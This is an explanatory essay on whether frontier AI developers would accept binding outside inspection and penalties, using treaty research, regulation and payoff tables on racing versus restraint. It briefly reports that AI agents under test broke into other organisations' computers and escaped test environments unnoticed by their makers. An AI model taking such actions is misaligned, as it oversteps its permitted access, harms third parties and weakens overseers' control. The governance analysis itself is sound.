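# Whether AI developers would accept binding external inspection and penalties, and what conditions produce acceptance

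## What accepting binding inspection and penalties means

Binding inspection is examination by outsiders whom the inspected party must legally admit. A penalty is a punishment that someone else imposes for breaking a rule, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or exclusion from a market. Governments apply both to drug makers, airlines and banks, and some treaties provide for the inspection of states. By 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States had begun to extend both to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

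In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, many of the industry's leaders said that governments could play a crucial part in supervising AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The open questions are whether developers would accept inspectors and penalties that they cannot refuse, and what leads any company or state to accept them.

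Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers usually prefer thresholds a court can check, such as computing power and money. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only companies that make very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

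### Voluntary testing, published policies and self-reporting

Outsiders already test frontier models, mostly on the developers' terms. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had more, usually under confidential contracts, and the developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. British and American government testers have still found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding, and developers can stop inviting them.

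In American federal policy, the practical difference between testing and inspection can look small. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to build a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. In November two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would make a similar review compulsory, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the agency missed its deadline. The tests might be the same under either arrangement, but under the bill companies could no longer decline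 them.

Published safety policies also fall short of external inspection because the company checks itself and writes the report, even when the law requires the policy. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois will go further by requiring a yearly third-party audit from 2028. A third-party audit is an assessment by a body that is neither the company nor the government. It is voluntary when the company chooses to commission it, but a statute can make it binding.

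Under self-reporting, even an honest developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. In November 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed such reports. She also said that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Inspectors might miss the same incidents, but they would provide a second check and would have no product to release.

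### Degrees of acceptance

Acceptance here means consent to inspection or penalties as conduct reveals it. It comes in degrees, which form a rough ladder:

1. Public support. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
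2. Signature, or failure to oppose. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.
3. Admitting inspectors. The nearest case under the AI Act so far is on paper: the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions in late August 2026, and Virkkunen said that the largest companies had answered.
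4. Obeying an adverse finding. The political scientist Beth Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on treaties, cites an estimate that governments comply with about 90 percent of the rulings of World Trade Organization panels.
5. Staying in when leaving is possible. In May 2026 Hungary's parliament voted by 133 to 37 to remain in the International Criminal Court, before a withdrawal that the previous government had announced could take effect, as the Associated Press reported in *Hungary’s parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026).

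Parties do not always climb the rungs in order. In 2025 judges of the same court found that Hungary broke its legal duty by failing to arrest the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during a state visit. Hungary has stayed in the regime, though under a different government from the one that refused to make the arrest. For a related reason, Simmons distinguishes first-order compliance, which is following the treaty's own rules, from second-order compliance, which is obeying a third party's ruling once the parties dispute what the rules require. Parties can follow a treaty's rules for years without anyone learning whether they would obey such a ruling.

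The weaker forms of acceptance commit a company to little. Lehane, for example, endorsed parts of a bill, which left his company free to fight the rest.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model providers, reports that the first letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although a misleading answer exposes it to a fine. Requests about the underlying models fall under a separate article, which lets the Commission require documents, according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, from the legal news service Mondaq. Under either rule, a written answer is weaker evidence of acceptance than opening a model to the AI Office's own evaluators, which the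 Commission can seek when the written information falls short.

### States consent and companies do not

A treaty binds a state only if the state ratifies it, or formally agrees to be bound, and Simmons stresses that ratification is voluntary. Companies can be bound by a law without ratifying it. For example, the AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their systems on the European market, as 高 (2026) noted in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

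A company's obedience to a law is therefore weak evidence of whether the company accepts it. Better evidence comes from its lobbying before the law passes, its litigation afterwards, any decision to relocate or withhold products, and how well it cooperates with inspectors.

Developers often lobby for some binding rules while seeking to limit others. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to review each developer regularly. It would also override some state laws and limit the penalty, since only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request.

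Litigation shows how a company interprets the law when it has something to lose. "AI must remain under human direction" (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the AI Act covers the agent incidents. Some argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico thought this broad interpretation could lead to the first court cases. A developer that brought such a case would be accepting inspection only of models it has already put on the market.

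Developers can attempt exit by relocating or by withholding their products. The European duties apply to products offered in Europe wherever the developer has its offices, so relocating does not avoid them. A developer that withholds its products from Europe avoids the duties but loses its European customers.

Companies bound by the same law differ in how readily they cooperate. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent one set of its August requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in its informal compliance talks. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered explanations of their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office judged the explanations insufficient and made formal requests, according to the Chinese site IT之家 in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. Some companies engaged early, some late, and some perhaps only because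 they received a formal letter.

This difference limits what evidence about treaties can show about AI developers. States choose to join a treaty, whereas companies fall under a law mostly because the legislature's authority extends to them. The closest corporate counterpart to a state's decision to join a strict regime is what a company asks legislators for, and the counterpart to a state's behavior as a member is how a company treats inspectors. Neither match is exact, so applying findings about one kind of party to the other requires an argument.

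### Two routes to an AI developer

The first route is national law. A legislature passes a statute that gives an agency the power to inspect or requires the company to hire an auditor, and that sets penalties. In the EU, the Commission can demand information, then evaluate the model itself, then order corrective measures, and it can impose fines. States created the EU by treaty, but its regulations bind companies directly, so for a developer EU law works like national law.

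The second route is a treaty. States agree on common rules for AI development and ratify them, and each state then requires the companies on its territory to admit inspectors, either from an international body or from the state itself. The developers themselves do not sign the treaty. Inspection can fail at two points on this route. A government may decline to ratify, perhaps because its companies lobbied against the treaty, or it may ratify and then meet resistance when it tries to bind those companies. Research on treaties is most relevant to the first point, and the history of regulated industries to the second. A government may also want inspection for its own reasons, such as fear of what a rival state is building, and those reasons can outweigh its companies' objections.

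### Who joins, and what joining changes

Membership figures can mislead. Suppose that ten countries run laboratories that do dangerous work, and that a new treaty requires outside safety checks on those laboratories. Only the six countries that already carry out such checks join. Compliance among members is 100 percent, and none of the four non-members carries out the checks, so the treaty appears very effective. But it has had no effect, because no country has changed what it does.

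This is the selection effect, in which those who join a regime are those who would have behaved that way anyway. The compliance rate can also understate a treaty's effect. Suppose all ten countries join, and two of the four newcomers introduce the checks while the other two cheat. Compliance falls to 80 percent, but the treaty does more good than before because two countries have changed their behavior.

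Simmons regards selection as a serious problem for almost all research on how treaties influence states, because states do not ratify at random. She describes the statistical remedies as highly imperfect. She also points out that governments could comply completely with trade agreements that require very little of them, and the effect would be modest. The usual term for this is depth, meaning how far an agreement requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In the first version of the example, the treaty had no depth for the six countries that joined.

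A law that covers every developer removes part of this problem, because the reluctant four can stay out only by giving up the market. But selection can return if companies help write the law, because they may steer it towards what most of them already do. The result would again be full compliance and little change. High compliance with an AI law therefore shows little about its effect unless we know what the developers did before it.

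### The rules in late 2026 and four explanations of acceptance

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US states have passed transparency laws, that only Illinois's requires audits, and that the federal audit bill was still under revision on 1 December. Most other outside scrutiny remains voluntary, including the auditing that six technology executives endorsed in a September accord with President Trump.

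Research on treaties and regulated industries suggests four views of why a party accepts enforcement. The first is that parties accept it only when the rules require roughly what they would do anyway. The second is that a party accepts it when it needs others to believe its promises, since a promise is easier to believe when breaking it has serious consequences. The third is that parties accept it under outside pressure, when refusing would hurt them more through lost markets, public anger or harsher rules later. The fourth is that acceptance depends on the terms of the regime, such as who inspects, what they may see and how a party can appeal, so the same party may refuse one design and accept another.

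## The view that enforcement is accepted only where it costs little

The case for this view starts with research on treaties. In the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers known as the managerial school observed that states mostly keep their treaties, although few treaties punish those that don't. The group concluded that punishment matters little. It argued that states break treaties mainly because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply or circumstances change, and it recommended clearer rules, technical help and more openness about what each state is doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but disagreed that punishment matters little. They thought that compliance was high because most treaties required very little of states.

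### Shallow treaties and the price of deeper ones

Downs and colleagues argue that the selection effect applies to writing treaties as well as joining them. They compare states to a school orchestra that still plays few wrong notes after cutting most of its rehearsals, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. States may likewise write only treaties they can obey without enforcement.

Downs and colleagues then argue that states have mostly chosen treaties that are easy to comply with. The first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. Its successor, SALT II, cut launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Even the Montreal Protocol, the much-praised treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force after most of the emissions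 cuts had already happened.

Downs and colleagues use a model to explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In it, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. The cheated country can respond only by returning to high tariffs for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if this punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if the cheated country never cooperates again, no treaty that cuts tariffs by more than about 37 percent will hold. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the general result requires only that the temptation grow faster than the benefit.

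States could agree on stronger punishments, but Downs and colleagues think leaders hold back because they expect that they will sometimes want to cheat too. In a recession, for example, a struggling industry may offer a government more political support for trade protection than the government would lose among voters. On this account, leaders prefer penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow it when they need it. Researchers have since used over 200 environmental treaties to test whether heavier penalties deter states from joining.

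The history of trade agreements fits the link between how much an agreement demands and how strongly it is enforced. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation nearly automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had no such enforcement, and Japan, Italy and the United States all built ships above its limits.

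But the trade case also counts against the strict form of the view, because governments accepted strong enforcement in the WTO where the obligations were demanding. Enforcement is easy to accept in a shallow treaty, but it is also largely unnecessary there. So the argument shows that deep cooperation usually requires penalties and that leaders are reluctant to create them, but not that they always refuse.

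Downs and colleagues also concede some exceptions. The treaties that removed medium-range missiles from Europe and cut conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons look deep, yet they had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspect that this depth is partly an illusion, because it is measured against a Soviet system that was disappearing. They may be right, but the same doubt applies to any estimate of what a state would have done without a treaty.

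### How a tribunal can make a deal worth less

It is puzzling that even states that mean to keep their promises are reluctant to accept enforcement, since a tribunal would also protect them when other states break theirs. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) looked at 100 treaties and found that only 20 let one party take another to a tribunal without fresh consent. Legal scholars usually explained this by saying that states want to keep control of their disputes or fear losing, but Guzman found neither explanation sufficient. Countries still negotiate when a tribunal is available, and 35 to 40 percent of WTO cases settle before a panel begins work. A state with many treaties will also win some cases and lose others, so the risks should roughly even out.

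His own explanation is that a tribunal's verdict leaves the two parties worse off overall. It damages the violator's reputation, which makes the violator's future promises less useful to it, but the victim gains nothing from that damage.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose countries A and B sign a treaty worth 10 to each while both keep it. In 70 cases out of 100, neither is tempted to break it. In 10 cases, one of them is mildly tempted because breaking the treaty would bring it 14. In the remaining 20, the temptation is strong because breaking the treaty would bring 24. Whenever one country breaks the treaty, the other ends up with −6.

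Without a tribunal, the tempted country breaks the treaty in all 30 cases. The two countries together get 20 when the treaty holds, 8 after a mild temptation (14 − 6) and 18 after a strong one (24 − 6). The expected joint value is 0.70 × 20 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.20 × 18 = 18.4.

Now suppose a tribunal always identifies the violator, and the damage to the violator's reputation is worth 8. A mildly tempted country would get only 6 by breaking the treaty, so it complies. A strongly tempted country would still get 16, so it breaks the treaty anyway. Compliance rises from 70 to 80 percent. But in the 20 percent of cases where a violation still occurs, the violator loses 8 and the other country doesn't receive it, so the pair gets 10 instead of 18. The expected joint value falls to 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 = 18.0.

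If the violator instead pays the victim 8 in money, its incentives are the same but the value stays within the deal.

| Arrangement | How often both comply | Expected joint value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tribunal | 70% | 18.4 |
| Tribunal; violator loses reputation worth 8 | 80% | 18.0 |
| Tribunal; violator pays the victim 8 | 80% | 19.6 |

The result depends on the mix of mild and strong temptations. With 20 mild cases and 10 strong ones, the tribunal would raise the joint value from 17.4 to 19.0 even without money damages. The example also omits the credit that each country earns in Guzman's model for agreeing to a tribunal. With the original mix, credit worth more than 0.2 to each country would make the tribunal worthwhile.

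Guzman therefore expects tribunals in agreements where they prevent many violations and where few violations would happen without them, a condition stated explicitly in the abstract of the working-paper version of *The Cost of Credibility*. He expects few tribunals in high-stakes agreements, because a loss of reputation will not stop a state that has a great deal to gain from breaking its word. He expects more where both sides are equally likely to be at fault, since a country that foresees being the usual defendant will object, and in treaties with many members, because the other members benefit from learning who is unreliable. He also expects them where violators pay compensation. Of the 20 treaties with a compulsory tribunal in his survey, 12 were investment treaties, under which a state that seizes a foreign company's assets must pay for them.

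The model only partly supports the low-cost view. A heavier penalty does more damage each time it is imposed, but it is imposed less often, and Guzman shows that either effect can be larger. He explicitly rejects the claim that states avoid tribunals simply because losing does them too much harm. The argument also depends on bargaining being difficult. If A and B could easily reach an agreement once a dispute arose, they would settle before the verdict and avoid the loss.

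### What states have agreed to

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute only if both states consent. A state can file a declaration under the Optional Clause, consenting in advance to the court hearing almost any legal dispute with other states that have filed one. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, report that 42 of 49 eligible states had declarations in force in 1934, under the court's predecessor. Under the present court, the number rose from 25 in 1947 to 37 in 1952–53 and then fell for a time. By about 2020, some 37 percent of UN members had accepted the clause.

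Many states that accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration limit their exposure. Their reservations exclude disputes by date, opponent or subject, and most declarations let the state withdraw as soon as it gives notice. States are more willing to accept the court through a clause in a treaty on a single subject, which covers only disputes about that treaty. Vermeer and Akande attribute this to the narrower risk, especially for governments that worry about cases over territory or armed conflict. They add that these clauses are harder to escape, because a state usually has to leave the whole treaty. Some of today's acceptance therefore reflects commitments that governments made decades ago.

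Some states withdraw when the court's jurisdiction begins to harm their interests. The United States ended its Optional Clause declaration after the court decided that it could hear a case brought by Nicaragua. In 2012, Colombia left a Latin American treaty on settling disputes after a ruling against it. Both had presumably expected acceptance to be less of a burden than it was. Russia had a similar experience but did not withdraw. In 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its objections to the court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties, and Georgia and Ukraine later used one of those treaties to sue Russia. If the view that states accept enforcement only when it burdens them little is right, it must refer to the burden they expect, which governments predict poorly.

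By contrast, a state that joins the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea automatically accepts compulsory settlement of disputes, but it may choose among several courts and kinds of arbitration, and it may exclude some subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities. Fewer than a quarter of the members have chosen the convention's own tribunal. The exclusions fit this view well, because they cover the disputes that a government would most hate to lose. But settlement of the remaining disputes is still binding, and many members have never filed an Optional Clause declaration.

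None of these figures shows whether joining changed what a state did. Simmons distinguishes the burdens of joining, which screen out insincere states, from the consequences of a violation, which can constrain a state after it joins. Political scientists have argued over which of the two effects explains compliance with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, and they impose fewer restrictions than other states do. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that most of the difference came from whatever had led those states to accept the article, including factors that researchers cannot observe, rather than from the legal commitment itself. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. They compared states that had accepted the article with similar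 states that had not, and still found a difference. Each method rests on assumptions about the unobserved factors, so the dispute remains open. If von Stein is right, even a binding promise that states have largely kept may have required almost nothing of them that they would not have done anyway.

### Enforcement aimed at others

In a more precise version of this view, Hovi and Skodvin (2017) argue in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* that the United States backs enforcement when it expects large changes in other countries' behavior and small changes in its own, and opposes it when it expects the reverse. If enforcement would change everyone's behavior a lot, the American position depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If it would change very little, the United States should be indifferent.

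Proponents of this view apply it to five treaties. The United States already had ozone rules much like those in the Montreal Protocol, so its negotiators proposed trade restrictions against countries that stayed out or cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could veto the harshest measures in the UN Security Council. It has stayed out of the International Criminal Court, which could prosecute American soldiers and officials, while most member countries don't expect their own citizens to fight abroad. In the WTO, enforcement threatened American practices as well as foreign ones, but American officials expected to win more cases than they lost. American negotiators also pushed for strict enforcement of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but the United States never ratified it.

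The pattern is plausible, but Hovi and Skodvin chose five prominent cases and drew on 14 interviews, mostly in Washington, so their study illustrates the pattern more than it tests it. They also count a position taken by the president's negotiators as support, which is why Kyoto qualifies. The WTO case shows that acceptance depends on net benefit, since the United States accepted a cost there in return for a larger gain. Low cost also cannot explain every country's acceptance of the Montreal Protocol, because some joined after seeing that they would otherwise lose access to Western markets.

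A small burden isn't always enough to win acceptance, either. Nearly all of Hovi and Skodvin's interviewees brought up sovereignty, and one said that it massively outweighs any material gain. President Obama's administration told the Senate that the UN convention on disability rights would require no new American legislation, and the committee that monitors the convention cannot impose penalties. Some senators still objected that foreign officials would be telling the United States what to do, and the convention remained unratified. Hovi and Skodvin reply that sovereignty decides the matter mainly when the material stakes are small. That defends their hypothesis for treaties with large stakes, but the hypothesis still predicts poorly for treaties with small ones.

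### From states to AI developers

If this view holds for frontier developers, a company will support audits of practices it already follows, since such an audit requires only fees and staff time. It will resist any outside power to stop a training run or a release, because a delay of a few months could lose a company its lead over its competitors. If Hovi and Skodvin's logic carries over, a developer will be keenest on rules that would require its rivals to change their behavior. For instance, a company with a large safety team would gain from a law that requires every developer to have one.

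The positions described earlier mostly fit this view. OpenAI endorsed parts of a bill on independent audits, and Anthropic proposed regular outside reviews while leaving the power to halt a model to a federal judge. New York's bill fits less well, since it lost even its audit clause before it became law. But developers might take the same positions to win trust or prevent stricter rules, so the fit is weak evidence for this view in particular.

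The view also risks being circular, because anything a developer accepts can be said afterwards to have cost it little. A fair test would estimate the cost before the developer takes a position, much as Downs and colleagues suggest measuring depth against existing behavior or its trend. The clearest evidence against the view would be a developer that supported giving a regulator the power to halt training and expected that power to be used on its own models.

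The argument carries over from states to firms least well where it depends on consent. Each major country usually has a veto in treaty talks, which keeps treaties from demanding much. Developers can lobby to weaken a law, but no single company can veto it, and companies with different costs may lobby in opposite directions.

Guzman's explanation for the lack of tribunals in high-stakes treaties also applies differently when the violator is a company. A state can ignore a tribunal if enough is at stake, so the tribunal adds to the parties' losses without preventing many violations. A company with offices, staff and customers in a country cannot easily ignore that country's courts. Penalties can therefore deter it even when the stakes are high, which gives a legislature more reason to include them and the company more reason to fight them. Fines are a pure loss for the developers as a group,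 like the lost reputation in the example, but they go to the public treasury and so are a transfer for society as a whole.

The argument about leaders applies better to AI developers. An executive might one day want to release a model before its safety tests are finished because a competitor is about to launch. That executive has the same motive as a politician to keep penalties affordable. California and New York cap fines for first violations at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Such a company could treat the fine as the price of breaking the rules. But legislators set that figure, and they may have had their own reasons.

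The closest evidence about companies in this literature comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least several times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space. Nearly all tanker owners installed them. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Better monitoring also helped, since an inspector can check for a tank in port more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean. Low cost may be necessary for a company's willing support, but the tanker owners complied despite strong financial reasons to refuse.

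## The view that enforcement is accepted by those who need to be believed

The tanker owners complied because ports could detain their ships. Other parties have asked for enforcement against themselves, for two reasons. Some asked because nobody trusts their word alone. If a government once seized foreign mines, investors may ignore its promise not to do it again unless someone can penalize it for breaking the promise. Others want to restrain themselves, but only if their rivals must do the same. A factory owner may support a pollution limit for the whole industry but refuse to adopt it alone.

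A party may ask for inspectors because it needs to be believed or because it wants its rivals bound, so the two motives are easy to confuse. If its rivals are not inspected, a party that needs to be believed still gains from inspection, and may gain more because it stands out, but a party that wants its rivals bound gains nothing.

### New democracies and the European human rights court

The European Convention on Human Rights, which governments negotiated in 1949 and 1950, lets people take complaints against their own governments to an international body. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) asked why any government would create such a body when its only purpose is to constrain what governments do at home.

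He compared three explanations, each of which predicts that different governments would lead the campaign for binding enforcement. If powerful states impose human rights on weaker ones, the democratic great powers should have led it. If ideals spread by persuasion, the oldest democracies should have led it. If governments want to protect their own political system from a future takeover, new democracies should have led it, because they had the most to fear.

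The new democracies led the push for binding enforcement. The established ones supported declarations of rights but joined dictatorships and transitional regimes in opposing binding enforcement. Moravcsik concludes that the new democracies wanted to constrain the governments that came after them. A later parliament can repeal an ordinary statute more easily than it can remove an international court. A stable democracy gains little from this protection and still runs the risk that the court will strike down some of its laws.

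The old democracies resisted enforcement, even though they presumably respected most of the listed rights already and it should have burdened them least. This counts against the view that parties accept enforcement only where it burdens them little. But Moravcsik's explanation covers only the founding. The original convention left individual complaints and the court's compulsory jurisdiction optional, and every member later accepted both. Fear of a dictatorship at home is unlikely to explain why the older democracies did so.

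The pattern may also be limited to Europe. In *Why Commit?*, Simmons found little evidence that new democracies joined the six core UN human rights treaties to lock in their institutions, although she still considered the explanation persuasive for the European convention. The difference may be that the UN treaties rely on committees rather than a court that can bind governments, so joining them constrains governments less.

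### Who joined the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court is a harder test, because its penalties fall on leaders personally. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) describes a design that leaves members few ways to avoid the court's jurisdiction. The court can try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed since July 2002 on a member's territory or by its citizens. Members cannot attach reservations or choose which cases to accept, and heads of state have no immunity. The prosecutor can open a case without a request from any government. A government that refers a conflict to the court must refer the whole conflict, so it cannot expose rebels to prosecution while shielding its own army.

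Members are protected mainly by a rule that the court steps in only when a country's own authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. Peaceful countries with good courts, such as the Scandinavian countries, therefore had little to fear from joining. It is harder to explain why autocracies that had recently been through civil wars also joined.

Simmons and Danner found that, other things being equal, autocracies with recent internal conflict were more likely to join the ICC than democracies with recent internal conflict. Their explanation is that these autocracies have more need to make their promises believable. Suppose an autocrat offers peace talks and promises that his army will stop attacking villages. The rebels have no reason to trust him, since no court in the country would punish him for breaking the promise. Joining the ICC exposes him to prosecution abroad, which makes the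 promise more believable. A democracy in the same position can point to its own courts, so it gains less from joining, while its soldiers and officials still face some risk of prosecution.

They also found that joining was associated with tentative steps towards less violence in the countries whose promises were otherwise hardest to believe. Their theory predicts this, but the selection effect would also produce it, since a government that already intends to wind down a war has less to fear from the court.

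Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, democracies with little internal violence, which can comply most easily, were the most likely to join the court, while non-democracies with a violent past tended to stay out. This fits the view that states accept enforcement when it requires little change from them.

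The two pairs of researchers differ partly because they compare different countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of peaceful democracies join, 50 percent of violent autocracies and 30 percent of violent democracies. Simmons and Danner would be right that violent autocracies join more often than violent democracies, and Chapman and Chaudoin would be right that peaceful democracies join most often. Simmons and Danner also accept the second point, since they found that both the least and the most vulnerable states joined readily. The two pairs still disagree about whether a violent past makes an autocracy more or less likely to join. Few countries fit that description, so the answer probably depends heavily on how a researcher defines recent violence and weak courts. The need to be believed may explain why some of the court's riskier members joined, but it is not needed to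 explain most of the membership.

Even for those members, joining is only a partial commitment, because an autocrat can join the court to be believed, then obstruct it. Simmons and Danner note that governments withheld evidence from earlier war crimes tribunals and denied travel documents to witnesses.

### Promises to investors and trading partners

Investment treaties deal with a simpler problem of trust. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host government has a strong incentive to promise low taxes and secure ownership. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government is tempted to raise taxes or seize the mine. Companies foresee this and may not build. Most modern investment treaties therefore let the investor take the government to arbitration without asking for the government's consent again.

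Competition for foreign investment, along with the need for trust, helps explain why so many countries signed bilateral investment treaties. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) studied the spread of these treaties between 1960 and 2000 and found that a country was more likely to sign after its competitors for investment had signed. A host government might manage without a tribunal as long as similar countries have none either. Once a neighbour with the same minerals and a similar workforce offers investors a tribunal, the government's promise alone looks worse. Competition therefore made credibility more valuable, and a country that would have preferred to sign nothing could still end up signing.

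Some governments may not have understood what they were accepting. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett's *When the Claim Hits* (2013) found that developing countries often paid little attention to the risks of investment treaties until an investor brought a claim against them, after which they signed fewer. A government that does not expect a tribunal to bind it is not knowingly accepting a constraint in exchange for credibility.

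Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig (2016), in *Why do some international institutions contain strong dispute settlement provisions?*, examined several hundred trade agreements between particular countries or regions and found that deeper agreements tend to have stronger procedures for settling disputes. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation needs enforcement, and it shows that governments often accept the two together. But it cannot show whether a government accepts enforcement to make its own promise believable or to bind its partner. Each side promises to open its market and wants the other to do the same, so the same tribunal serves both purposes.

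### The bargain over nuclear inspections

The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s is a better case for telling the motives apart. The treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons. All other members had to do without them and open their civil nuclear industries to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

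West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would hurt them commercially. They were building reactors and fuel plants for a growing world market. Inspectors might interrupt work at their plants or carry designs away, while their American and British competitors would have no inspectors. Much of this complaint was about unequal treatment rather than inspection itself.

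In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the agency inspect nuclear facilities in the United States too, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. The American offer was meant to spread the commercial burden of inspection, and so make inspection acceptable to the countries the United States wanted to bind. Inspecting American power stations could not stop the United States from building weapons, which it already had and which the treaty let it keep.

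The offer helped but was not enough by itself. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan until 1976, after further negotiations over how the inspections would work. The equality was also partly symbolic, because the American offer was voluntary and the agency, which has a limited budget, has inspected only a small share of the American plants open to it. The other countries seem to have cared about the principle that their competitors were liable to inspection, even if inspectors seldom came.

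The United States could make this offer because it risked little by doing so. A leading AI developer that opened its laboratories to reassure competitors would risk more, because inspectors would need to see the systems that contain its most valuable secrets.

### What inspection changes for two firms

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone may be safer if all AI companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. A table with invented numbers shows what inspectors could do about this. Two firms each choose either to race or to restrain themselves, for example by finishing their safety tests before they train a larger model. Higher numbers are better for the firm that gets them.

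| | Firm B restrains itself | Firm B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A restrains itself | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Firm A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both firms like mutual restraint best. But if A restrains itself while B races, A gets 0, which is worse than the 2 it would get by racing too. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint brings A an average of 6*p* and racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two firms that both want to hold back may still race if, for example, each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back.

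Inspection can solve this problem without penalties. If outsiders can see inside both firms and report that both are restrained, each is better off staying restrained. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each firm and mutual racing is worth 2, so each would accept inspection that reduced its payoff by up to 4.

Now suppose that racing while the other firm holds back is worth 9 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. Each firm then does better by racing whatever the other does, which is the true prisoner's dilemma. Being certain that B will hold back now makes A more tempted to race. A penalty can remove the temptation if its expected size exceeds 3, so if inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty has to be worth more than 6. Fast detection can also reduce the temptation. If B finds out halfway through and starts racing too, A gets 9 for half the time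 and 2 for the rest, an average of 5.5, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping its word.

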